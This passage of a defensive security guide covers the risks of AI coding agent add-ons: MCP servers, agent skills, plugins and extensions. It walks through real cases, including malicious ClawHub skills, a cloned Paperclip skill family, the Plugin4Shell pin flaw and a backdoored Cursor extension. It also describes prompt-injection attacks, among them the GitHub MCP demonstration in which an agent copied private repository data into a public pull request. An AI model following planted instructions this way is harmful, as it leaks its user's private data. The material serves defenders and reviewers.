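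| Do the tools do what their descriptions claim? | A comparison with the code, or a test that records file changes and network connections |
| How will anyone notice a change? | A pinned version for a local server; regular comparisons of the tool list for a remote one, although these can't reveal changes to its code |
| Which files can it open? | The sandbox's rules, and a test in which the server fails to read a harmless file outside its permitted folder |
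| Which systems can it contact? | Rules for outgoing connections and, if it fetches web addresses, tests of redirects and internal addresses |
| Who can call it? | A test in which it refuses a request without a valid token |
| What does its token allow? | The token's permissions, and confirmation that the server rejects tokens meant for other services |
| Which other servers share the session? | The inventory, with duplicate tool names and access to private data marked |
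| Could someone investigate a suspicious call? | A sample log entry that shows the tool, its arguments and the user |

In the booking example, the documentation search needs access to only one folder, so the developer should put it in a sandbox before using it again. For the issue tracker, the developer can keep dated copies of the tool list and replace the token with one that covers only the repositories the work requires. If the work involves only public issues, the token needs no access to private repositories.

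## Assessing agent skills

An agent follows a skill's instructions with the developer's permissions, so a skill can do harm even though it looks harmless next to a tool server. The booking website's developer has three agent skills.

Anthropic introduced the agent skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Li, Wu and colleagues report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, and that the major community marketplaces don't require a security review before publication.

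### How a skill loads

Developers usually get skills from a marketplace or public repository, often with a single command. The harness then loads each skill in stages, so that a large collection doesn't fill the model's context window. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares this design, known as progressive disclosure, to a manual with a table of contents, chapters and an appendix. According to Anthropic's *Skills overview*, loading starts with the metadata.

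1. The model sees each skill's name and short description, and reads the main file, SKILL.md, only when the skill fits the task or the developer calls for it.
2. If that file refers to another document, the model reads it when the task requires it. A skill might keep its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, for example.
3. If the instructions mention a script, the agent runs it and receives only the output.

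The agent needs only a script's file name and any arguments to run it. The computer executes the code, and the harness returns whatever the script prints. According to Anthropic's documentation, the code itself never enters the context window. The agent could read the script first, and a developer can ask it to, but normal loading doesn't include that step.

A model that resists every malicious instruction it reads can therefore still run a malicious script. The script's author also controls its output, which could falsely report success or contain a prompt injection.

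The metadata needs checking too, because it can lead an agent to use the skill for more tasks. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a skill presented as a messaging integration. Its metadata file contained instructions for the agent to use the skill for every question and to route each interaction through a background script.

### Why neither the text nor the code is enough

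*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions include a mandatory last step, to run a backup script on the finished file, which would probably seem sensible to someone who hadn't read the script. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed address. On its own, it looks like an ordinary upload tool, which could be harmless if the user had chosen the file and the destination. A reviewer has to read both the instructions and the script to see that the skill sends the user's edited presentations to a stranger.

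Zhao and colleagues present this as a real-world skill, but the server's address contains the name of SkillJect, a published method for generating skill attacks, so the skill may have come from researchers rather than criminals. A reviewer would face the same difficulty in either case.

Even a reviewer who reads every file in a skill may not know what it will do. Its behavior depends on which documents the model opens and how it carries out vague instructions, and a script can download code that didn't exist during the review.

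### What the format leaves open

In a threat analysis from April 2026, since revised, Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. They identify 19 attack scenarios in seven categories. A malicious skill can gain trust through supply-chain compromise or abuse of consent. Once active, it can use prompt injection, run code or steal data. It can also spread to other agents or outlast the session, for instance by changing the agent's memory files.

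Li and colleagues trace the worst of these threats to three properties of the format:

- Skills have no boundary between instructions and data. A filter can't treat instructions in a skill file as suspicious, because giving instructions is the file's purpose.
- A single approval can give a skill lasting permissions. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a skill ran ransomware after the user had approved it once.
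- A skill doesn't have to make a binding statement of the access it needs. The specification has a field for allowed tools, but Willison (2025) points out that the field is experimental and that support for it may vary between agents.

A developer's protection depends on the harness that runs the skill. The same skill can run in a sandbox through Anthropic's API and with the developer's full permissions in Claude Code, although Claude Code now also offers isolation modes.

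Li and colleagues conclude that incremental fixes alone can't solve these problems. Without a binding declaration, they argue, nobody can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough for a given skill. This is too pessimistic for a developer who knows what the skill is for and can set limits to match. A skill that writes commit messages, for example, has no reason to contact an outside server, whatever its author declares. The argument is stronger for marketplaces, which have to judge huge numbers of skills without knowing how people will use them.

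### Weaknesses in 31,132 skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement of agent skills in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). In December 2025, they collected 42,447 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files, non-English skills, and skills whose repositories no longer existed. The last group may have included malicious skills that had already been taken down.

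Their program, SkillScan, searched the text and scripts for suspicious patterns and then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the 12,847 candidates in context. It flagged 8,126 skills (26.1%) for at least one of 14 weaknesses, which fall into four categories:

- prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a comment
- data exfiltration, such as sending the developer's environment variables to an outside address (13.3% of skills)
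- privilege escalation, such as requesting more access than the job needs (11.8%)
- supply-chain risks, such as dependencies without a fixed version

To validate the results, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing SkillScan's output, and a third helped them resolve disagreements. They found weaknesses in 63 skills. SkillScan flagged 52 of these, for a recall (the share of skills with weaknesses that it flagged) of 82.5%. It also flagged 8 skills without weaknesses, so its precision (the share of flagged skills that had weaknesses) was 86.7%. Half of these false alarms were legitimate security tools. The 11 skills it missed included some that described harmful actions in innocent language, assembled a web address from pieces, or delayed harmful code until a condition was met.

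At these error rates, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so 26.1% is a fair estimate of the share of skills the researchers themselves would have called vulnerable. They give a range of 23% to 30%.

The odds of a weakness were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for skills with only instructions. The abstract's phrase "2.12× more likely" overstates the difference, because 2.12 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If the figure comes from a simple comparison of the two groups, about 40% of skills with scripts and 24% of the others had a weakness, which makes a weakness about 1.7 times as likely in skills with scripts.

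### Vulnerable and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a flaw that an attacker can exploit, while a malicious skill is written to do harm. For example, a vulnerable skill may not specify a dependency's version, so anyone who took over the dependency could run code on the developer's machine. The developer can often repair or restrict a vulnerable skill and keep using it. After running a malicious one, the developer has to assume that it stole every credential it could reach.

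Liu and colleagues' 26.1% covers both kinds, along with risky patterns that may be legitimate, because SkillScan can't reliably tell them apart. They report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but this isn't a count of malicious skills, because they assigned a severity to each pattern in advance and didn't investigate each author's purpose. For instance, downloading and running an outside script counts as high severity, though legitimate installers do that too.

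Zhao and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Snyk that counted security issues and confirmed malware separately. Of 3,984 skills, 1,467 (36.8%) had at least one security issue, and 534 (13.4%) had a critical one. These figures are not malware rates; 76 skills (1.9%) carried a confirmed malicious payload.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Much of the evidence about malware comes from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (11.9%), of which 335 appeared to come from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026).

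The campaign exploited people's trust in documentation. Its skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and automatic updaters, and their instructions told the user to first install a program, which was malware that stole passwords and other credentials. Of the other six skills, two hid a backdoor in working code, where ordinary use triggered it, and a fake weather tool stole the agent's configuration file. Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal.

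By 16 February 2026, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count. The marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen to under 8%.

Other early estimates were higher. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites Bitdefender's early February figure of about 17%. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) cites reports of 1,184 malicious skills that month, or roughly 20% of those listed. The last two figures imply a marketplace of about 5,900 skills, little more than half the size Koi gave for 16 February. These early percentages depend heavily on the day of the count and on whether it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed.

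Zhao and colleagues later found a much lower share of malicious skills. They downloaded 66,157 ClawHub skills on 20 April, investigated 2,473 that their scanner had flagged, and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.9% of the total. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the malicious skills. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. The true number in April may have been higher, because the researchers didn't review the skills their scanner had passed. The methods behind the two estimates also differ, so the drop from 11.9% to 0.9% is only a rough guide to how the risk changed.

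### Cloned skills that changed later

A skill can also become malicious after people have checked it. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on the marketplace skills.sh that imitated Paperclip, an AI tool with its own set of skills. The attacker copied Paperclip's whole repository under a similar name. The copied skills first appeared on skills.sh unchanged on 5 July 2026. On 11 July, the attacker added malicious setup instructions, and the skills reached the marketplace's trending list the same day.

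Progressive disclosure helped hide the attack. The main skill files described legitimate tasks and referred to a setup document, which the agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. The document presented a malicious download as part of the only supported installation method. Other skills in the family led to the same document indirectly, so a reviewer could read one of their main files in full and find nothing wrong. The malware searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets.

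Zenity, a security company, spotted the altered skills on 1 August, after they had been available for three weeks. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The same attacker had also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. One attacker is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that skill marketplaces had much weaker monitoring than PyPI.

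By 2 August, the marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* puts "1.7 million downloads" in its headline, although the article explains that these aren't unique users. The total is the sum of the install counts for all the skills in the family, several of which were near 300,000. A developer who installed six of the skills could be counted six times, and an automated build system could be counted again on every run. The total also includes installs from before the attacker changed the files. It doesn't show how many agents opened the setup document or how many people lost credentials, and Zenity doesn't know the number of victims.

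Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete installed copies, so developers have to find and remove those themselves. An attacker who took over a genuine skill's repository could make malicious changes under a name that people already trusted.

### Three ways to check skills

Researchers have built several automatic checks for skills. The table compares three from 2026. SCS (Zhao et al., October) analyses text and code together. BIV (Wu et al., May) compares a skill's declarations with its contents. SkillGate (Yang et al., July) screens skills as they arrive.

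| | SCS | BIV | SkillGate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills in the test | 117 | 404, of which 44 were real-world samples | 150, all handmade |
| Benign skills in the test | 117 | 502 | 1,500 |
| Malicious skills caught | 95.2% | 92.8% (64% of the real-world samples) | 76.9% |
| Benign skills wrongly flagged | About 24% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Alarms that were right | 80.2% | 97.2% | 87.5% |
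| Cost | About 59,000 tokens per skill | Language-model analysis of every skill | About 420 input tokens and 0.8 seconds per skill |

The tests used different skills, so the table doesn't rank the programs.

#### Joining text and code

SCS treats a skill's instructions as part of the program. A language model translates each relevant step into a simple operation, such as reading a file or running a script. SCS links these operations to the ones in the skill's scripts, then tracks where each piece of data came from, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. Fixed rules raise an alarm if, for example, sensitive data reaches a network request. In the PowerPoint case, SCS can follow the user's file from the editing instructions into the upload script.

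Zhao and colleagues tested SCS with five language models and report an average accuracy of 85.6%, which implies that SCS wrongly flagged about a quarter of the benign skills. It did much better on ClawHub, where it flagged only 3.7% of all skills, so at most 2.8% of the benign ones. The benchmark's benign skills were evidently harder to judge than average, perhaps because they included ClawHub's most-installed skills, which may do more than a typical one.

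SCS missed about 5% of the malicious skills in the benchmark. It can overlook functions that its rules don't cover, as well as secrets in files with unremarkable names. The models also make errors when they translate steps into operations. In a separate test, they translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps correctly.

#### Comparing declared and actual behaviour

BIV uses a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading credentials or sending network requests. It compares the capabilities that a skill's metadata declares with those that appear in its code and instructions.

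Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found at least one mismatch in 80.0%. The figure was 91.0% when they counted each skill separately and included mismatches that didn't fit any of their groups. A mismatch alone is therefore weak evidence of malice. A second classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it could label to causes such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. The researchers checked whether skills had the capabilities that BIV reported, but they didn't validate the intent labels. BIV predicted that 8.8% of the skills were malicious, far more than the 0.9% that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in April.

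Wu and colleagues report a detection F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.949, but they generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using published methods. Of the 44 real-world samples, BIV caught 28 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 38 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The real-world set is small, but a developer should give those results more weight than the overall score.

BIV can miss obfuscated code and code whose behavior is determined at runtime. It also doesn't record where data goes, so a connection to the skill's own service looks the same as one to an attacker's server. A malicious skill that declared file and network access might show no mismatch.

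BIV's fixed rules can still catch malicious code that language models rate as safe. One real-world presentation skill had a single line in a long JavaScript file that gave an outsider remote control of the machine. Two models acting as BIV's judge rated the skill safe, as did a separate model-only check, but BIV caught it because a rule overrode the judge.

#### Screening skills on arrival

SkillGate intercepts a skill's text before the agent receives it, either at installation or when an MCP server delivers the skill during a session. Yang and colleagues describe this as "runtime" detection, but SkillGate doesn't monitor what the skill does.

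SkillGate first compares the text with 530 suspicious patterns. In the test, 67% of the files matched none, and SkillGate passed them without using a language model. For the rest, it sent GPT-5.4 mini only the passages around each match. This cut input tokens by 77% compared with sending every file in full.

But SkillGate missed about 35 of the 150 malicious skills. The patterns failed to match 15, and the model wrongly cleared about 20 more. Some attacks got through because their text was encoded in unusual ways. The installation check reads only a package's Markdown documents, so it could have read the setup document in the Paperclip campaign but not the upload script in the PowerPoint skill. Yang and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about SkillGate, which is optimistic because its list of patterns is public.

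To see what a skill does, a reviewer has to run it in an isolated environment and record its file access and network connections. Zhao and colleagues did this with the skills that SCS had flagged on ClawHub. Code that runs only on a certain date or machine could still go undetected.

### How often an alarm is right

A scanner's false alarms matter a great deal when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, the share of alarms that are right is:

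0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 10,000 skills, first with the 11.9% that Koi found and then with 1%. The counts are rounded.

| | 11.9% malicious | 1% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills | 1,190 | 100 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 1,130 | 95 |
| Good skills flagged | 440 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 72% | 16% |
| Malicious skills missed | 60 | 5 |

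The scanner is equally good in both cases, but when 1% of skills are malicious, about five out of six alarms are false. An alarm still raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to 16%. A clean result lowers it to about 1 in 1,900, if attackers haven't adapted their skills to evade the scanner.

Based on the published error rates, if 1% of skills were malicious, about 41% of SkillGate's alarms would be correct, compared with 30% of BIV's and 4% of SCS's. The SCS estimate was much too low for ClawHub, where close to 1% of skills were confirmed as malicious. The researchers confirmed 25% of SCS's alarms there, because it flagged a much smaller share of good skills than in the benchmark. A team choosing a scanner should therefore test it on skills the team already knows well and count the false alarms.

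The share for a whole marketplace may also be wrong for a particular skill. A skill from a colleague is probably safer than average, while one from a new publisher with a name close to a well-known product deserves more suspicion.

### The three skills in the booking example

The commit-message skill contains only text that the developer wrote, so it needs little more than an occasional check that it hasn't changed. Anyone who can merge code can change the test-writing skill, so the team should review changes to it as carefully as changes to a program.

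The release-checklist skill needs the most review because it comes from a stranger and includes a script. The developer should read its main file, every document it refers to and the script itself, and find out what the script downloads. A trial run in a sandbox with a fake credential could then reveal unexpected file access or network connections. The developer should save a copy of the reviewed version so that later changes are easy to find. But this skill is part of a plugin that updates itself, so an update could replace the reviewed version as soon as the next day.

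## Assessing plugins, editor extensions and their updates

The booking developer's plugin and editor extension both update themselves, so a reviewer has to assess both the installed versions and how new versions reach the machine.

### From publisher to installed copy

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where the harness can fetch each plugin. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the source is often a Git repository, which the plugin's author usually controls, so the marketplace may not hold any of the code. An editor extension is normally a finished package that the publisher uploads to a registry and the editor downloads.

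Different parties vouch for different things along the way.

| Step | Who vouches for the add-on | What they vouch for | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | The publisher | This is the code they meant to release | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the account |
| Listing | The marketplace | At most, that someone reviewed one version | Later versions |
| Consent | The developer | They want the add-on | Whether they know about every hook, script and server inside it |
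| Download | The harness or editor, if it checks | The files match the version it requested | Whether that version is safe |
| Update | Often nobody new | The name and source are the same as before | What the new version does differently |

A marketplace's reputation can also lead people to trust code that nobody there examined closely. In June 2026, the security company AIR got a test skill into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. AIR said the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents and that every scanner it tried marked the skill safe, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The stars were for the whole repository, which held 156 skills, so they were no evidence about the new one.

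Every part of a Claude Code plugin inherits the user's full permissions, and a skill can lead to a command, then a script, then an MCP server (Red Hat, 2026). The user approves only the installation, not each of these individually. Red Hat also warns that updates have no pinned version or hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is in the author's repository at that moment. This is true of catalogue entries without a pin, but catalogues can pin plugins, and Anthropic's community marketplace does.

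A bad release may soon be able to reach users of several harnesses at once. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cursor and the hosting company Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and MCP server configurations. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes the format as vendor-neutral. A plugin author, or an attacker who took over the author's account, would no longer have to package the same plugin separately for each product.

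### When an update adds a hook

Suppose the reviewer approves version 3.2 of the booking developer's plugin, whose only hook checks code style. Version 3.3 could add a second hook that does something else. The plugin would keep the same name, author and marketplace listing, and the developer might never see a new approval request.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, tested malicious updates that added hooks to plugins. The updates achieved their intended effects in 77.0% of 1,000 runs across seven harnesses. The tests assumed that the user had already installed the plugin and received the update, so the figure measures how often the attack succeeded after that point, not a user's overall risk.

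The seven harnesses included Codex CLI, although recent versions ask users to review changed hook definitions. A reviewer should therefore test this control with a harmless hook before relying on it. The vendors had not replied to the researchers when the study appeared.

### Repository takeovers

The person who controls an add-on can change too. An author may sell the project, abandon it or lose control of the account, while the marketplace keeps pointing to the same address.

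AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that 925 skills already in use were open to this kind of attack and were taken over through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These figures come from AIR's earlier SkillJacking research. They show how many users can depend on repositories that change hands, but AIR's summary doesn't specify how many of the 134,000 agents ran altered code rather than just having one of the skills installed.

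Some caution is warranted here, because AIR writes in the same summary that its test skill "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents, although the skill collected only the user's email address. AIR argues that a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach internal systems, which is plausible but didn't happen in the test.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning is the usual defence against both hostile updates and takeovers. The catalogue records the hash of one reviewed commit, and the harness should install only that commit. A new owner can then add anything to the repository without changing what users receive.

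On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not fully enforce version pins. The four agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but did not verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make them install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. GitHub's documentation describes pinned installations as immune to such changes, so it would have misled developers who relied on it.

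To fix this, the harness only has to compare what it received with the pin and stop if they differ (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Microsoft had shipped no fix by 21 September |
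| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix a product it was retiring |

Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages again on 27 September and found no sign of a fix in Copilot's changelog. Unless Microsoft has announced one since, a reviewer should assume that a pin in Copilot can fail. Google moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to its Antigravity CLI in June. Anyone who still uses Gemini CLI with plugins should expect the flaw to remain and either switch to another harness or remove plugins whose repositories they don't control.

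The checklist for unfamiliar projects gives Claude Code 2.1.196 and Codex 0.131.0 as minimum versions. That Claude Code version includes the Plugin4Shell fix, but the Codex version doesn't, so a developer who uses pinned plugins in Codex needs at least 0.146.0.

Many teams could have missed the fixes. By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier that security tools use to track vulnerabilities. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes, none of which concerns pins.

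#### How serious was it?

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. The term fits a plugin that is already installed and updates itself, but the attacker first has to control the plugin's repository. That could happen through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of ownership. AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents refers to the products' users, not to machines an attacker reached.

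The flaw still matters a great deal for organisations that reviewed each plugin and pinned the result, because they were relying on a check that didn't exist. It matters less for companies that never reviewed plugins, since they had little protection to lose.

AIR also has a commercial interest in how people respond. It sells a marketplace for agent add-ons, recommends vetted marketplaces over open ones, and says that customers of its marketplace and filter were not affected. But it argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the harness resolves the pin. Both statements could be true if AIR's products do more than list plugins, for instance by supplying their own copies of the code. A buyer should ask which step provides the protection.

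#### Was it the first?

Research and attacks on the supply chain for AI agents predate Plugin4Shell, so AIR is wrong to call it "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". AIR's reason is that earlier research had targeted the model or the agent itself, but its own test skill and its work on repository takeovers both concerned the distribution of add-ons. AIR even presents Plugin4Shell as the third part of the same story. Attackers had also put hundreds of malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace by February.

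The study by Li and colleagues described a weakness in how harnesses handle updates more than a week before AIR's post, even if the cases above arguably exploited people's trust rather than a flaw in software. AIR may well have made its discovery earlier, since it found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. It is more defensible to make the narrower claim that this was the first public case of several coding agents failing to enforce a pin.

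### The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions offered a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that an attacker had altered without taking over the extension's publisher or repository. Cursor's *Security notice* says the copy was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and that at most 5,000 users were affected.

The altered extension collected details such as the computer's name, the username, working folders and the names of environment variables. It also tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely. According to Cursor, this step would usually fail because the code had errors and because turning on the login service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines.

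Affected machines need repair even if the backdoor failed and nobody could have logged in. Cursor warns that the extension still added the attacker's login key, installed programs that kept running after the extension was removed, and sent the computer's details to the attacker.

Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313. The next day, Cursor revised it to cover 2.1.312 as well, on both Windows and macOS. The Japanese edition of the revised notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists different file hashes for 2.1.313, so someone who had searched only for the hashes in the first notice could have missed the altered copies of that version.

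#### How the attacker published it

A member of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were fine and that only Cursor users were affected, according to coverage in The Register cited in *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor agrees that Anthropic didn't publish the altered copies and that the attack didn't use a flaw in Anthropic's product.

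Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, gave the first public explanation of how the attacker had published an extension under Anthropic's name. The attacker had obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which provided Cursor with model training and inference. The key gave access to stored records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of these records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

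The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, where they found more credentials. One of the stolen credentials let them put the altered extension directly in the cache that supplied Cursor's marketplace. Open VSX, the public registry from which the marketplace gets its extensions, never had the malware, so a reviewer who checked the extension there would have found nothing wrong.

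This explains how the attacker published the extension, but not why the marketplace or the editor accepted it. Cursor's account doesn't identify a check that should have caught the difference between the cached package and the one on Open VSX. It also doesn't explain why the altered copies stayed available for 11 hours, although Cursor says it removed them as soon as it detected them.

The figure of 5,000 is also an upper limit, because it counts users who, according to Cursor's November update, requested particular cached versions that day and "potentially received" the altered build. Cursor found no tampering with its other extensions, and its separate plugin marketplace was not affected.

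Recording only the extension's name, publisher and version in an inventory, or pinning only its version number, would have helped little because the altered copies appeared under Anthropic's name with ordinary version numbers. Comparing the downloaded file's hash with one from a trusted source would have revealed the substitution.

### Choosing an update policy

Slow updates also carry risk, though both incidents make automatic ones look dangerous. The security company Backslash counted 12 security fixes in Codex CLI over seven weeks, according to *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026). The most severe flaw let a downloaded project run code when the developer asked Codex to display changes, without involving the model or showing an approval prompt.

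If fixes arrive at a steady rate of *r* per day and a team waits *d* days before installing each one, the team is missing *r* × *d* available fixes on average. For Codex, *r* was 12/49, or about 0.24 per day, so a team would be missing about 0.24 fixes on average with a one-day wait, 1.7 with a week's wait, and 7.3 with a 30-day wait. These numbers are only a rough guide because fixes often arrive in batches and differ in importance. A typical plugin will have fewer fixes.

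The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly someone catches a bad release. A one-day wait would have avoided the altered Claude Code extension and the Paperclip campaign's two malicious Python packages, which defenders caught within two hours. Even a seven-day wait would not have avoided the altered Paperclip skills, which remained available for three weeks. In these few cases, waiting a week would have offered no more protection than waiting a day, and it would have delayed fixes for longer.

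Waiting also relies on somebody else to notice the problem, so it works better for a popular extension from a large company than for a plugin with a few dozen users, where the developer installing an update may be the first person to look at it closely.

The main policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Delay in security fixes | Exposure to a bad release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic updates | Little or none | From the moment the release appears |
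| Updates after a short wait | The length of the wait | Releases that nobody catches during the wait |
| Pinning | Until someone reviews a new version and moves the pin | Little from later releases, if the harness verifies the pin |
| Private marketplace that links to publishers' repositories | Until the organisation approves a new version | Much the same as pinning, if its entries have pins |
| Private marketplace with its own copies | Until the organisation approves a new version | Whatever its reviewers miss, or an attacker puts on its server |

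Pinning also creates work, because someone has to watch for fixes and update the pinned version. If nobody does this, the reviewed version gradually accumulates publicly known vulnerabilities.

With a private marketplace, a central team does that job, which suits a company with hundreds of developers. The marketplace can also remove the condition Plugin4Shell needs, but only if it hosts its own copies of the plugins. If its catalogue still sends the harness to the publisher's repository, the publisher or a thief still controls what the harness fetches.

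However, hosting copies creates a new target for attackers. Cursor's marketplace cached copies of extensions from Open VSX, and the attacker altered those copies while the originals remained unchanged. An organisation that runs its own marketplace has to restrict who can write to it, store hashes of the approved packages elsewhere, and check downloads against those hashes.

The best update policy differs between components. The harness and the editor should normally update automatically, because they receive frequent security fixes and contain the checks that other protections rely on. Pinning a plugin's version works only if the harness enforces the pin correctly, so a team that froze both its plugins and its harness could have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw indefinitely.

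Delaying updates makes more sense for add-ons, especially those that contain hooks or scripts. Before approving a new version, the reviewer should compare it with the old one and look first for new hooks, scripts, MCP servers and dependencies. A change of owner or repository should prompt a fresh review even if the code looks much the same. If a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the team may have to shorten the delay or disable the add-on until someone can review the update.

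For the booking website, a private marketplace would be too much work for one plugin. The developer can turn off the plugin's automatic updates, keep the version they reviewed, and check for a newer one each month. They can also update the editor extension by hand a day after each release, or sooner if the release fixes something urgent. These steps would reduce the number of components that change by themselves from eight to four, leaving only the model, the harness, the editor and the remote issue tracker.

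## Tracing attacks that pass through several components

The booking website's developer could assess every component separately, find nothing alarming and still have an unsafe environment. The issue tracker is supposed to read public issues, open private repositories and post comments, and the harness is supposed to pass on the model's requests. But if the model follows instructions in a stranger's issue, it could use these functions to copy private code into a public comment.

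A leak like this needs three things in the same session: text from a stranger, access to private data, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination "the lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. An attacker who wants to run code needs only a route from the planted text to something that executes commands, not access to private data.

Stolen data may leave through a feature that doesn't look like a communication channel. Rapid7 describes a 2026 flaw in OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS, which automatically loaded remote images in the model's replies. A hostile tool result could lead the model to include secrets from the session in an image's address, and the app then sent them to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. Rapid7 knew of no real attacks that used the flaw. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a poisoned web page could get the model in Google's Antigravity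 editor to collect credentials and code from the editor and send them out by using a browser agent to visit a malicious site.

### Drawing the connections

Reviewers can look for such combinations by drawing the environment as a graph. Each component is a point, and so is each place where a stranger can write and each thing worth protecting. Three kinds of arrow connect the points:

- **Influence:** the content of one point can change what another does. A public issue can influence the model, and a settings file can influence the editor.
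- **Data:** information can move from one point to another, for example from a private repository into the prompt.
- **Authority:** one point can make another act with rights that it doesn't have itself. The model has no access to the repositories, but its requests can make the issue tracker use the developer's token.

The leak in the booking example needs four arrows.

| From | To | Kind | How it works |
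| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public issue | Model | Influence | The issue tracker returns the issue's text, and the harness adds it to the prompt |
| Model | Issue tracker | Authority | The harness passes on the model's requests with the developer's token |
| Private repository | Model | Data | The issue tracker returns the files that the model requested |
| Model | Public comment | Data | The issue tracker posts the text that the model supplied |

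To find ways a stranger could run code, the reviewer starts wherever the stranger can write and follows the influence and authority arrows until they reach something that executes commands. To find leaks, the reviewer also follows the data arrows from each secret. A leak is possible if a component that the stranger can influence also receives the secret and can pass it to a place the stranger can read.

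Thirteen components make 156 ordered pairs, although most are not connected. The graph shows what could happen but not how likely it is. The first arrow in the table works only if the model follows the planted text, so the reviewer should write next to each arrow what has to go wrong and what could block it.

### The GitHub MCP leak

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this kind of leak. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account that owned a public repository and several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue in the public repository and asked the agent to look at the open issues.

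The agent, which used Claude 4 Opus, read the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so no real user's data was stolen.

The server was genuine and its tools worked as intended. The mistake was letting one session combine a stranger's text with a token for both public and private repositories. Invariant Labs first calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, then explains, more accurately, that it isn't a flaw in the server's code. There is therefore no fixed version to install.

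Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers think developers can avoid the leak by checking each action carefully, but suspect that many choose "always allow". Even a careful developer might approve the early calls, because agents normally read their users' own repositories, and the attack only becomes apparent at the pull request.

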